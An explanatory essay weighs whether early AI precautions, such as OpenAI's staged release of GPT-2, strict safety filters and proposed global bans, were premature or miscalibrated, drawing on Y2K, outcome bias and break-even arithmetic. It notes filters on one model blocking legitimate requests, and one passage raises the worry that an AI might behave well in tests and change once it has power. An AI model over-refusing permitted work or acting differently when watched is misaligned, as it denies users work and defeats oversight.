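# When early AI precautions carried real costs, and what follows from them

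## What counts as a costly precaution and how to judge it afterwards

A precaution is a measure against a harm that nobody has yet shown to occur. AI developers have withheld models from the public, released them in stages, and put filters between models and their users. Governments have ordered emergency shutdowns and passed laws before engineers had agreed on the standards those laws refer to. Some of these measures were costly, and critics argue that some came too early or went too far.

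The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, prepared with guidance from more than 100 independent experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems gain abilities quickly while evidence about their risks comes in slowly. Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for firm data.

### Some basic terms

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what text comes next. With further training, it can answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on a computer. What it has learned is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

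A company that keeps a model's weights on its own servers and lets customers send requests over the internet can refuse requests, close accounts, change the safeguards overnight or withdraw the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, and the developer cannot take it back. That makes misuse harder to prevent and to trace, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* (2026), a policy institute's summary of the safety report. Open-weight models also limit how much time a precaution on a closed model can gain. They catch up with closed systems in only a few months, according to *Beyond the binary*, by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank.

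A safety classifier is a second, smaller automated system that checks the requests sent to a model and the model's answers, and blocks those it classifies as risky. The stricter its makers set it, the fewer dangerous requests it lets through and the more harmless ones it blocks (false positives). Choosing how strict to make it is hardest when knowledge is dual-use, meaning useful for both beneficial and harmful ends. For example, an engineer repairing a flaw in a bank's software and a thief hoping to exploit it may type the same question, and the same explanation would help both.

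### Too early, or too broad

A precaution is premature if it comes before the risk exists in practice. Critics considered OpenAI's 2019 decision to withhold the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, premature. A precaution is miscalibrated if the risk is real but the measure is too broad, too strict or badly aimed, as when the filters on Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 blocked legitimate requests along with dangerous ones.

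A precaution can be premature or the wrong size, and the two faults need different remedies. A premature measure may become appropriate later if the risk arrives, but a filter that blocks biology students along with poisoners will still block too much. Defenders of a measure also tend to answer the easier charge by showing that the danger is real, which doesn't establish that the measure was the right size.

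Either mistake can impose several kinds of cost, and different people pay them.

- Blocked users ask for something legitimate and get a refusal. They notice at once and complain, so this cost tends to enter the record.
- Delayed benefits fall on people who would have had the use of a model, or of something that others built with it, months sooner. Most of them never learn what they missed.
- A careful developer that waits can lose ground to less careful rivals. Its customers move, and the danger stays where it was or grows.
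- A measure that keeps dual-use knowledge from attackers can keep it from defenders too, which weakens the people who guard against the attack.
- A warning that comes to nothing costs credibility, and those who gave it may need that credibility for a later one.
- Rules are hard to undo. A company can loosen a filter in an afternoon. A legislature needs a majority to repeal a law, and by then firms and officials may have arranged their work around it.

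### Why hindsight misleads

Suppose an accident has a 10% chance of happening and would cost $1 billion, and spending $20 million would prevent it. The expected loss is $100 million, so the precaution is worth buying. Yet nine times in ten the accident would not have happened without it, and the $20 million will look wasted. Whether the decision was good depends on the odds and stakes as people could know them at the time, rather than on the outcome, which is partly luck.

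People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its outcome. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man with heart pain could have a bypass operation that would raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation itself. His doctor went ahead. The students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when they read that the operation had succeeded and −0.05 when they read that the man had died, although the odds and the doctor's information were the same in both versions. Each student rated both versions, and many said they had remembered and repeated their earlier answers, which probably narrowed the gap. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a replication with 692 people,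 found the bias again.

People who know how something turned out also overstate how likely that result looked beforehand, as the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found in 1975 work that Baron and Hershey cite. Someone who knows that no disaster came will tend to think the danger had always looked small.

Outcomes still carry some information. Baron and Hershey grant that they can hint at facts only the decision-maker had, and that a run of similar decisions can reveal something about the odds. A single case in which nothing goes wrong reveals very little. If one expert puts a risk at 10% and another at 1%, the first sees a 90% chance that nothing will happen and the second a 99% chance, so a harmless outcome hardly favours either estimate. Ten independent risks of the same kind make a better test. The chance that all ten come to nothing is about 35% on the first expert's figure and 90% on the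 second's, so that result would be some evidence for the lower estimate.

### The year-2000 bug

That arithmetic assumes that the precaution did not affect the outcome, but often it did. A precaution that works removes the evidence that it was needed, which is known as the preparedness paradox. The standard example is the repair of computers before the year 2000, and people still disagree about whether those repairs were needed.

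Programmers in the 1960s and 1970s wrote years with two digits to save expensive storage. Many programs would therefore read the year 2000, stored as 00, as 1900, and would miscalculate ages, reject valid cards and sort new records into the wrong place. Software faults were familiar, but Thomas (2017) points out in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* that this one could hit very many systems at the same time. Thomas, who had led the consulting firm Deloitte's international work on the problem, puts the worldwide cost of repairs at $300 billion to $500 billion but admits that the evidence for the figure is thin. Very little went wrong on January 1, 2000.

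The senators who had overseen the American effort concluded that it was justified and that the spending, about $100 billion in the United States, was necessary. They published their final report, the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), within two months of the date change. Thomas gives examples of what the repairs prevented. In a 1998 test, a Swedish nuclear utility set its reactor's computers forward to January 1, 2000, and the computers shut the reactor down. The British Ministry of Defence found that a date fault would have disabled its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles. The research firm IDC estimated that American organisations still spent another $13 billion fixing minor problems in 2000 and 2001, according to Fox Business' *Y2K*.

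The economist Quiggin (2005) argued in *The Y2K scare* that most of the money spent on preparing for Y2K was wasted. His best evidence is that countries and firms that did little to prepare had few problems, when on the official account they should have suffered most. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and a British task force had advised travellers to stay away from Italy and Germany for five weeks around the new year. Eastern Europe, poorer countries and many small firms almost ignored the problem.

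Defenders answer that the unprepared benefited from the work of the prepared. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* argues that software suppliers sent their corrections everywhere, and Thomas adds that automated tools cut the price of repairs from a dollar or two per line of code to a few pennies. Quiggin had already answered a version of this argument. He argued that borrowed know-how could not have saved Italy if the danger lay in vast numbers of devices that each needed checking, and that if it could have, Australia should have waited and borrowed it too. But not everyone could have waited, because somebody had to write the corrections first.

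Italy is also a weaker comparison than it looks, because it shows what happened with less preparation rather than none. Thomas reproduces figures showing that in 1999 the United States spent $195 per telephone line and Italy spent $97, using telephone lines as a rough measure of how many digital systems a country had. The full gap was probably wider, because the American total for that year, $34 billion, was only about a third of what the country spent overall.

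Another IDC estimate, reported by Computerworld, falls between the two camps. IDC estimated that about $70 billion was overspent worldwide, which is a little over a fifth of its $320 billion figure for total costs and far less than "most".

On this evidence the bug was a real risk and the repairs to critical systems were worth making. The serious complaint is that the repairs extended too far beyond those systems, so the year-2000 effort belongs with the miscalibrated precautions. How much was wasted is still unknown, partly because hardly anyone tried to find out. Australia spent an estimated 12 billion Australian dollars, but its government's 17-page account of the programme did not compare costs and benefits. Quiggin attributes the excess to lopsided incentives. A manager who advised waiting would be blamed for any failure and get little thanks for the savings, while a manager who advised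 repairing everything could credit the repairs for a quiet new year. Quiggin later recalled in *Y2K* that everyone claimed victory afterwards. The preparedness paradox thus protects wasteful precautions from criticism as well as hiding the merit of good ones.

### Three questions for every case

The absence of harm after a precaution does not settle whether the precaution was justified. Three questions help narrow the dispute: what the decision-makers knew at the time, what happened when they lifted the precaution, and what a narrower measure would have cost.

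In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner reviewed 88 health and environmental cases that critics had called false alarms, and found that only four were. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted and there was high scientific confidence that the suspected risk did not exist. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, and in another third the evidence was still unsettled. Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false alarms is misplaced. That conclusion is stronger than their count supports, because their definition excludes precautions that responded too broadly to a real risk.

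What people know about a risk can change within months. In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasters expected 2 to 3% of embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts, pumps and factory equipment, to fail at the date change. Tests in the last quarter of 1999 suggested 0.001%. The Senate committee based its verdict on testimony and research from 1998 and early 1999, so the verdict is better supported for money companies spent then than for money they spent in December 1999. Quiggin thinks the evidence was decisive by mid-1999, because many organisations had already entered their 2000 financial year without any critical system failing. The Australian Treasury also dissented, advising that firms had time to plan for a problem with a known date and that the greatest immediate threat was a loss of confidence, according to The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*.

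Lifting a precaution is the closest thing to an experiment on whether it was needed. Once a developer releases a model it had withheld, or loosens a filter, the precaution can no longer explain an absence of harm. But if no harm follows, that doesn't show that lifting the precaution earlier would have been safe, because other people may have built defences in the meantime, perhaps thanks to the delay. Slow harms may also take years to appear. Nobody could run this test on the year-2000 computer repairs, because nobody was going to put the faults back.

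Quiggin's narrower alternative, known as "fix on failure", was to repair the few systems that must never stop and fix the rest as they broke. This suits failures that people can see, but Thomas describes one that went unnoticed. From January 2000 a computer system in nine British hospitals miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them got wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome. Nobody found the fault until a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies with the condition.

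Sometimes a narrower measure is clearly better than either a ban or no action. In the 1970s American regulators considered banning nitrites in cured meat. Nitrites can form carcinogens in the body, but they also prevent botulism, an often fatal food poisoning. As Hansen and Tickner recount, the Department of Agriculture instead ordered lower nitrite levels in 1978 and required an additive that blocks the carcinogens from forming. Within a year of the start of monitoring, nearly all bacon had no measurable amounts of these carcinogens.

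A narrower measure can be too slow. In 1976, after a new strain of swine flu infected soldiers at an American army base, one member of the government's vaccine committee proposed making a vaccine and stockpiling it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. The director of the Center for Disease Control and a few colleagues privately rejected the idea because people would fall ill and perhaps die while the doses were on their way. About 40 million Americans were vaccinated. The epidemic never came, and the campaign led to some deaths. Stockpiling the vaccine would have avoided most of that harm, but if the epidemic had come, people would have caught the flu while waiting for their doses.

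## The argument that acting too early is the cheaper mistake

The officials who rejected a vaccine stockpile in 1976 thought it better to vaccinate people needlessly than to vaccinate them too late. Many people who worry about advanced AI reason the same way and prefer to err on the early side. Their asymmetric-risk argument is that preparing for a disaster that never comes wastes some money and effort, while the loss from a disaster nobody prepared for may be enormous and permanent.

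People can accept this argument without expecting a disaster. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, doubts that AI is on course to cause human extinction, but admits that his doubt may be a failure of imagination and sees "no better time to take prudent steps to guard against worst-case outcomes". He is quoted in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) puts the argument more bluntly before opposing it. He asks whether it would not be wildly irresponsible to expose the whole species to even a 1-in-10 chance of annihilation.

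### Waiting for a clear signal

Yudkowsky argued in 2017 against waiting until the danger is clearer, because he thought no clear signal would ever come. He started from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley had students fill in questionnaires while smoke seeped into the room. Three-quarters of the students who sat alone reported it, but only 10% of those who sat with two actors pretending not to care did. Yudkowsky thinks the others held back for fear of looking foolish. A fire alarm removes that fear because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He expected no such alarm for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. He thought experts would go on disputing every sign of it until somebody had built it.

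Yudkowsky also distrusted experts' sense of how far off a technology is. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. These cases are hand-picked, and one could as easily list inventions that experts expected soon but that never arrived. Such a list wouldn't refute Yudkowsky, who grants that "fifty years" is sometimes right and claims only that the forecast feels equally solid when it is wrong. By 2025 MIRI's *The Problem* described AI of this kind as seemingly within reach, and Yudkowsky was still complaining about embarrassment. He told Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, that people have "a long history of not wanting to sound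 alarmist".

In 2017, Yudkowsky asked researchers to start work on making AGI safe, and asked anyone who planned to start later to spend a couple of hours every six months writing down the best plan they could think of. These were small requests and are hard to object to. In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares call for a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. They argue that disaster is almost certain without the ban, which is different from arguing that even a small chance of disaster would justify it. Readers who accept only the second argument need to know how likely disaster must be to justify a given level of restriction.

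### The break-even probability

Let *p* be the probability of the harm and *H* its size. Let *C* be the cost of the precaution and *e* the share of the expected harm that it removes. Without the precaution, the expected loss is *pH*. With it, people pay *C* and still face an expected loss of (1 − *e*)*pH*. They come out ahead if *C* + (1 − *e*)*pH* is less than *pH*, which simplifies to:

*p* > *C* / (*eH*)

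The right-hand side is the break-even probability. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and halves the expected loss from a $1 trillion catastrophe. It breaks even at a probability of 1 ÷ (0.5 × 1,000), or 0.2%. If the chance of catastrophe is 1%, the $1 billion removes an expected loss of $5 billion, so even someone who is 99% sure the catastrophe won't happen should pay it.

In this arithmetic, a $1 trillion loss is exactly a thousand times as bad as a $1 billion loss. Many people would pay extra to avoid a loss from which nobody could recover, and for them the threshold is even lower. But the threshold rises in proportion to the cost of the precaution. If the same precaution cost $100 billion, it would break even at 20%, and the fact that nobody can rule out the catastrophe would no longer be enough to justify it.

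### Precautions that do harm

The costs discussed so far are sums of money known in advance. A precaution can also do serious harm, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein criticizes the precautionary principle on that basis. In its strong form, the principle puts the burden of proof on whoever creates a risk and requires governments to regulate even when nobody can show that harm is likely. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) argues that the principle gives no direction, because every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk and is therefore forbidden. For example, strict rules on genetically modified crops guard against unknown dangers to health, but they may deprive very poor people of cheap and nutritious food. *A Concluding Note* (2005), the last part of Sunstein's book *Laws of Fear*, explains that people still find the principle helpful because certain hazards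 stand out in their minds and they overlook the others.

If the $1 billion precaution in the worked example also had a 0.1% chance of causing a $1 trillion loss, its expected cost would rise by $1 billion, and the break-even probability would double from 0.2% to 0.4%.

The size of the catastrophe also matters much less when the precaution could cause an equally large loss. In the plain formula, any cost looks small next to a big enough harm, but here raising the stakes raises both sides of the comparison. If both losses were $100 trillion instead of $1 trillion, the threshold would be about 0.2%, and no further increase could push it below that, because the precaution would still have to remove more catastrophic risk than it adds.

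Some precautions that looked prudent would have done wide damage if they had lasted. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a May 2026 essay by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, describes the US government's campaign against encryption software, which it feared criminals would use to hide from the police. The government restricted exports, proposed that every encrypted system give the authorities a way in, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and policy changes eventually undid the restrictions, and online banking and shopping came to depend on encryption.

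Defenders of early action can reply that few precautions risk catastrophe. A worldwide ban might, since Bostrom warns that enforcing one could require a control apparatus that pushes the world towards totalitarianism, or could start conflicts between countries that accuse each other of cheating. A research programme on AI safety carries hardly any such risk, so Sunstein's objection counts much more against the ban than against the research.

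### The price of delay

Slowing a technology down also postpones whatever good it would have done. Bostrom has calculated that cost twice, with very different results.

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated what humanity forgoes by settling space later. If ten billion people could live around an average star, each second of delay in settling the local supercluster of galaxies means losing more than ten trillion potential lives. Bostrom still concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny part of the total, whereas extinction loses all of it. One percent of a billion years is 10 million years, so cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

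This is the most extreme form of the asymmetric-risk argument, and it works only if people who may never be born count as much as people alive today. In the 2026 paper Bostrom counted only the living. Delay is deadly for them because about 170,000 people die every day and a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, might cure ageing and disease. He compares building one to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Suppose people would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence, and another 1,400 with it because their death rate would stay at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone, people can expect to live another (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 whenever *x* is below 97%.

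Even on these assumptions, an immediate launch is not always best, because safety work can lower the risk first. Roughly, waiting is worthwhile as long as another year of work cuts the risk of extinction by more than the share of people who will die during that year. If the risk starts at 20% and each year's work removes a fifth of what remains, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of about three years, followed by a launch at a risk of about 10%.

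The model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. Bostrom assumes that everyone has a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, which gives an average of 40 remaining years. But 170,000 people die each day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the world's population. Using 0.8% in the formula lengthens the wait in the example to about eight years and lowers the risk at launch to about 3%.

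The choice to count only living people matters far more. On that view, a year's delay is worth it only if it cuts the risk of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points. By Bostrom's 2003 reasoning, which also counts future people, a ten-millionth of a percentage point is enough. This gap comes from a disagreement about ethics, so better evidence about AI cannot close it. Bostrom does not claim to have settled the disagreement. The forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* opens with a note that he had meant to analyse the question from the other ethical view as well, and that important factors are missing.

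In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom calls the paper's position abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. People who share Yudkowsky's pessimism can even accept the model, because never launching is the best choice in it if the risk is extremely high and safety work achieves almost nothing. Bostrom's conclusion is more cautious than readers might expect from the 97% figure. He favours moving quickly until such a system exists and then perhaps pausing briefly before putting it to full use.

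### A hundred precautions

Cheap precautions can become expensive when they are taken repeatedly. If each catastrophe has a 1% probability, about 99 precautions will turn out to be needless for each one that was needed. A hundred precautions like the one in the worked example would cost $100 billion. On average, one of them would halve the damage from a real catastrophe, saving $500 billion. The expected savings still exceed the cost, but there is a 37% chance that none of the hundred would be needed and the $100 billion would prevent no damage.

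A precaution that passes the test on its own is still justified when its cost is added to those of other precautions. But people who repeatedly overestimate danger can spend more than they save. If the real probability is 0.1%, a thousand precautions cost $1 trillion and save $500 billion.

The argument becomes reckless when people treat small chances as much larger ones. Dick Cheney, then vice-president of the United States, held that the government should treat a 1% chance of catastrophe as a certainty. In the worked example, where a 1% chance justifies spending up to $5 billion, his rule would justify spending up to $500 billion. Sunstein rejects the rule, according to City Journal, because it would seem to require closing the country's borders in case a cargo ship carried a nuclear weapon, and the resulting poverty might kill thousands. The London Review of Books' *Worst-Case Scenarios*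 warns that the rule can lead to "undifferentiated paranoia".

Precautions also compete for limited money. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) imagines a society that faces 10, 20 or 1,000 hazards that could be catastrophic, with no idea how likely any of them is, and as many others that are bad but not catastrophic, some of which have a 90% chance of happening. Removing any one hazard is expensive. If the society always deals with the possible catastrophes first, it may have nothing left for harms that are almost sure to come. A precaution should therefore do more good than the next best use of the money, not just break even. People also lose trust in warnings after several have come to nothing, and that loss doesn't show up in any budget.

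### Odds that nobody can measure

All these calculations require a value for *p*, and there is no agreed value for AI catastrophes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that the published estimates have no real foundation. A sound estimate requires either a record of similar events, which car insurers have, or an exact model of the process, which poker players have. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither and instead report personal judgements, which often differ by factors of ten or more.

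Past dangers and false alarms don't provide the missing record either. Yudkowsky and Soares point to dangers that people ignored, such as leaded petrol and Chernobyl. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) counters with predicted catastrophes that never came, including Malthus's famines and the year-2000 bug, and notes that Yudkowsky once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity by 2010. The reviewer adds that someone who keeps predicting doom can still be right. A review in Lawfare finds that the risk of extinction depends on three open questions that may be impossible to settle in advance: how hard it is to give an AI the goals its makers intend, whether an AI with other goals could overthrow humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

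Knowing the break-even probability makes an exact value of *p* unnecessary. If forecasts run from 1% to 20%, a precaution that breaks even at 0.2% is worth taking under all of them. Sunstein makes the same point with a computer-security rule that costs $100 million and brings benefits of somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion. The government should adopt the rule even though nobody can say how large the benefits will be, because even the lowest estimate exceeds the cost. The method fails when forecasts fall on both sides of the break-even probability. If they run from 0.01% to 10%, the decision depends on which forecast is right.

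Narayanan and Kapoor would rather fund research to narrow the range. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then settled the matter. Narayanan and Kapoor think the danger of an AI turning catastrophically against its makers' intentions is similar, in that the true risk may be zero and research could reveal that. They expect organisations to trust AI with important decisions only after it has proved reliable in smaller ones, so a system that misread its orders would fail early. Others worry that a capable system might behave well during tests and change once it had power. Narayanan and Kapoor regard that as an engineering problem and note that better AI also helps to detect deception. Much of the dispute over *p* is about whether good behaviour when little is at stake predicts good behaviour when a great deal is. If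 it doesn't, further tests may never settle the question as telescopes settled the asteroid's path.

Sunstein (2005), in *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle*, a chapter of *Laws of Fear*, proposes his own precautionary principle for dangers whose odds are unknown. He calls it the Anti-Catastrophe Principle and bases it on maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates the rule with a choice between two gambles. The first pays $100 or gets you shot, and the second pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, you should take the second.

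That example is easy because the safe choice gives up only $50. Gardiner, following the philosopher John Rawls, argues that maximin makes most sense when nobody can estimate the probabilities, the worst case is intolerable, and the chooser cares little about what the riskier option might add. He also requires the threat to be credible. In the 2024 article, Sunstein doubts that the condition about gains holds for AI, since a society that removed every worst case would also lose great improvements in wealth, health and safety. He therefore wants regulators to ask how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and what they give up by avoiding it. Yet he ends close to those who want early action. He considers strong protective measures reasonable when a real catastrophe has unknown odds and it would be imprudent to wait and learn, and adds that "if we end up taking too many precautions,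 well, so be it".

Narayanan and Kapoor also raise an objection that doesn't depend on *p*. They hold that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of contested beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their 2026 essay requires stronger justification for measures that act on undemonstrated harms, that burden companies instead of the criminals who misuse their products, or that bypass ordinary lawmaking. The journalist Derek Thompson, whom they are answering, thinks AI meets that standard because it develops dangerous abilities that even its makers don't foresee. The principle also has a problem, because a government that leaves a technology alone is itself acting on a contested belief that the danger is small, and the people who would suffer if that belief were wrong have not agreed to it.

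### Precautions that others ignore

A precaution can fail because too few people take it. The precaution in the worked example removes half the expected harm. If it removed only 1%, because other developers carried on as before, the break-even probability would rise from 0.2% to 10%. If it removed only 0.1%, the break-even probability would be 100%, so the precaution could at best break even if the catastrophe were certain.

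Kapoor and Narayanan think that attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands belong near that end of the scale. Nuclear controls could target enriched uranium, which a bomb needs and which is hard to produce. But the main techniques for building AI are common knowledge, so restrictions would gain a few months at most. Bostrom adds that a pause could make matters worse by pushing work to less scrupulous developers or into secret military programmes. If chips and algorithms kept improving during a pause, progress afterwards could also be sudden and harder to control.

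A delay of a few months can still be valuable if someone uses the time. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves acknowledge that testing models before release could give defenders more time to prepare. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after the first AGI exists, when researchers can study the real system, so a short delay at that point might remove a good deal of risk. A developer with a lead over its rivals could use it to delay without any treaty, and the delay would end when a rival caught up. Bostrom warns that such leads are now only a few months long.

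Supporters of a worldwide ban would answer that if a precaution fails because others ignore it, it should bind everyone. A ban would raise *e*, but it would also raise *C*, because someone has to inspect data centres and deal with countries that refuse, and everyone gives up the benefits. If a ban removed 80% of the expected harm where a lone company's restraint removed 1%, the ban could cost eighty times as much and still break even at the same probability. In the worked example, that comes to $80 billion. Stopping the development of advanced AI everywhere would cost far more, so the ban's supporters need a higher probability or a harm greater than $1 trillion, and Yudkowsky and Soares claim both.

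## Withholding a model or releasing it in stages

A company can hold back its own model without a treaty or a law, and several have done so, though this may remove little of the danger. Some kept a finished model to themselves. Others chose staged release, making a model available in steps and watching how people used it at each one. In 2019, this meant releasing smaller versions of the model first. Most leading developers now keep their weights on their own servers, so staged release usually means admitting a few users first or disabling some features, as the forum post *Staged release* explains.

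### GPT-2 in four steps

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The model could write several coherent paragraphs before drifting into nonsense, which was remarkable at the time. AI researchers normally publish a model along with the paper about it. This lets other scientists verify that the model performs as its makers report, according to Shevlane's thesis *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, which draws on 42 interviews with people in the field.

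OpenAI instead published four versions over nine months. Their sizes are in parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published alongside |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Samples of text from all four sizes, to help others build detectors |
| August | 774 million | A first report on the experiment and a template agreement for sharing models |
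| November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

OpenAI gave its reasons in a 2019 report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, by Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues. The company feared that people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others by email and fill social media with abuse. Larger versions wrote more coherently, so OpenAI released the smallest first and used what it learned to decide about the next.

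OpenAI also gave four research groups early access to the larger versions. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University asked people to judge news stories, and OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group found GPT-2's stories credible, against 83% for real New York Times articles. The comparison favoured the model because a person had picked out good samples, as a propagandist might. In a later Cornell study without hand-picking, the 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10 for credibility, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI cited the small difference between the last two scores as a reason to release the full model.

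Detection was less reassuring. OpenAI's program recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but most of the posts such a program flags could still be human-written. Suppose machines wrote 1% of a million posts, and the program also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing. It would catch 9,500 machine-written posts and wrongly flag 49,500 human ones, so people would have written about five of every six flagged posts. OpenAI thought a usable detector would need to be at least 99.9% accurate.

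OpenAI also watched online forums where people had organised disinformation or hate campaigns. Solaiman and colleagues found some talk of misusing GPT-2, mostly from people with little technical skill, but no sign that anyone was building the tools to do it. They believed press coverage of OpenAI's announcement had prompted the talk, which had declined by May. In November the company reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It acknowledged that it would probably not have noticed a skilled criminal group or a foreign government.

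By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. A student in Munich announced he would publish his copy, then changed his mind after talking to researchers. Students at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that they could. By November others had released models larger than GPT-2, so the final months of the staged release served more as practice than as a safeguard. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway, to give the field a complete example of a staged release.

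### What nine months cost and what they bought

Within a day or so of the announcement, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard estimated in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) that training a copy of GPT-2 in a month would cost roughly $50,000, for ten rented servers at about $5,300 each. Trial and error might double that. Someone who bought lower-grade hardware instead could do it in ten months for about $20,000.

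At that price, the delay stopped small organisations but hardly hindered the user Howard feared most, a foreign government trying to swing an election. He thought the best defence against machine-written propaganda would come from large numbers of people using the same tools, and the delay denied those people access. But he also valued a couple of months' warning. Security researchers who find a software flaw tell its makers before they tell the public, and Howard wanted AI researchers to do at least as much. He said he didn't know whether OpenAI should have released the model.

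The delay did little harm. Developers used the smaller versions to build grammar checkers, chatbots, games and a code-completion tool. By August anyone could download a model whose writing was nearly as credible as the full version's. The clearest harm was to outside scientists, who could not check OpenAI's results on the full model unless they negotiated access or trained their own.

OpenAI had hoped to have time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society get used to such models, according to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). It did get some research done on bias and detection. A few other developers copied its caution, including the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, which held back the larger versions of GROVER, a model that wrote fake news.

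The practice did not last. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* describes how companies settled on testing a model, adding safeguards and then releasing it. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts a later attempt at a staged release that failed. In 2022 Stability AI opened its image generator Stable Diffusion through a website and planned to publish the weights afterwards, but somebody leaked them 12 days later.

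### What people took GPT-2 to prove

Many academics were scornful in 2019. They said that GPT-2 was only a larger version of an existing model, that OpenAI was betraying its name, and that the talk of danger was a way to get headlines. The first complaint overlooks what Howard pointed out at the time, that a technically unoriginal model can still show the public, and anyone with bad intentions, what has become possible.

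OpenAI had warned of misleading news, impersonation, abusive posts, spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money). Jack Clark, who was OpenAI's policy director and later co-founded Anthropic, reviewed these predictions in 2024 in *Import AI 375*. He concluded that all of these harms had happened, but mostly with far better systems released much later, and that they had so far mattered less than he expected.

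The team had also misjudged who would misuse the technology. It asked what an "evil OpenAI" would do with it, but few organisations have that much skill and money. Misuse spread when companies built interfaces that anybody could use. In Clark's view, the most disruptive use so far was filling the internet with low-grade text to make money, which nobody at OpenAI had listed.

Clark draws three lessons for policy from this. First, people who know a technology well can often foresee what it will do, but they are bad at predicting when, on what scale and how severely. Second, warnings need experiments behind them. OpenAI had tested fake news articles but had nothing comparable for impersonation. Third, some dangers can't be contained once the technology becomes cheap enough. Clark puts the cost of training GPT-2 at about $50,000 in 2019 and about $250 in 2024.

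Clark's most uncomfortable lesson is that withholding a model can encourage others to copy it. He suspects fewer people would have copied GPT-2 if OpenAI had simply published it, because fewer would have wanted to prove the company wrong. This is hard to test, and his own examples are mixed. He names GROVER as one of the models the delay encouraged, but its makers followed OpenAI's example and withheld the largest version.

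By 2024 Clark had also become wary of ambitious regulation. He argues that governments rarely give back powers, so advocates should prefer a few measures that would be good in any future. His example is the original GPT-2 announcement's proposal that governments track what AI systems can do and how they affect society. He is much less keen on licensing AI development or halting it worldwide. He accepts that strict rules may prove necessary if the technology keeps improving as he expects, but doubts that their supporters have weighed the drawbacks.

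In a March 2025 post about its approach to safety, OpenAI described its handling of GPT-2 as "outsized caution". It said it had then expected AGI to arrive in one sudden leap, so the only way to practise was to treat weak systems as if they were dangerous. It now favoured releasing systems, learning from how people used them and improving the safeguards.

Miles Brundage, who worked on the GPT-2 release and later led OpenAI's policy research, accused the company of rewriting history. In *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, Nolan (2025) quotes his reply that none of the caution rested on a belief in sudden leaps. He said OpenAI had released the model in stages and shared what it learned at each one, the same approach the company now says it believes in. Brundage was more worried about the burden of proof. He read the post as treating concerns as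 alarmist unless someone has "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers", which he called a very dangerous attitude towards advanced AI.

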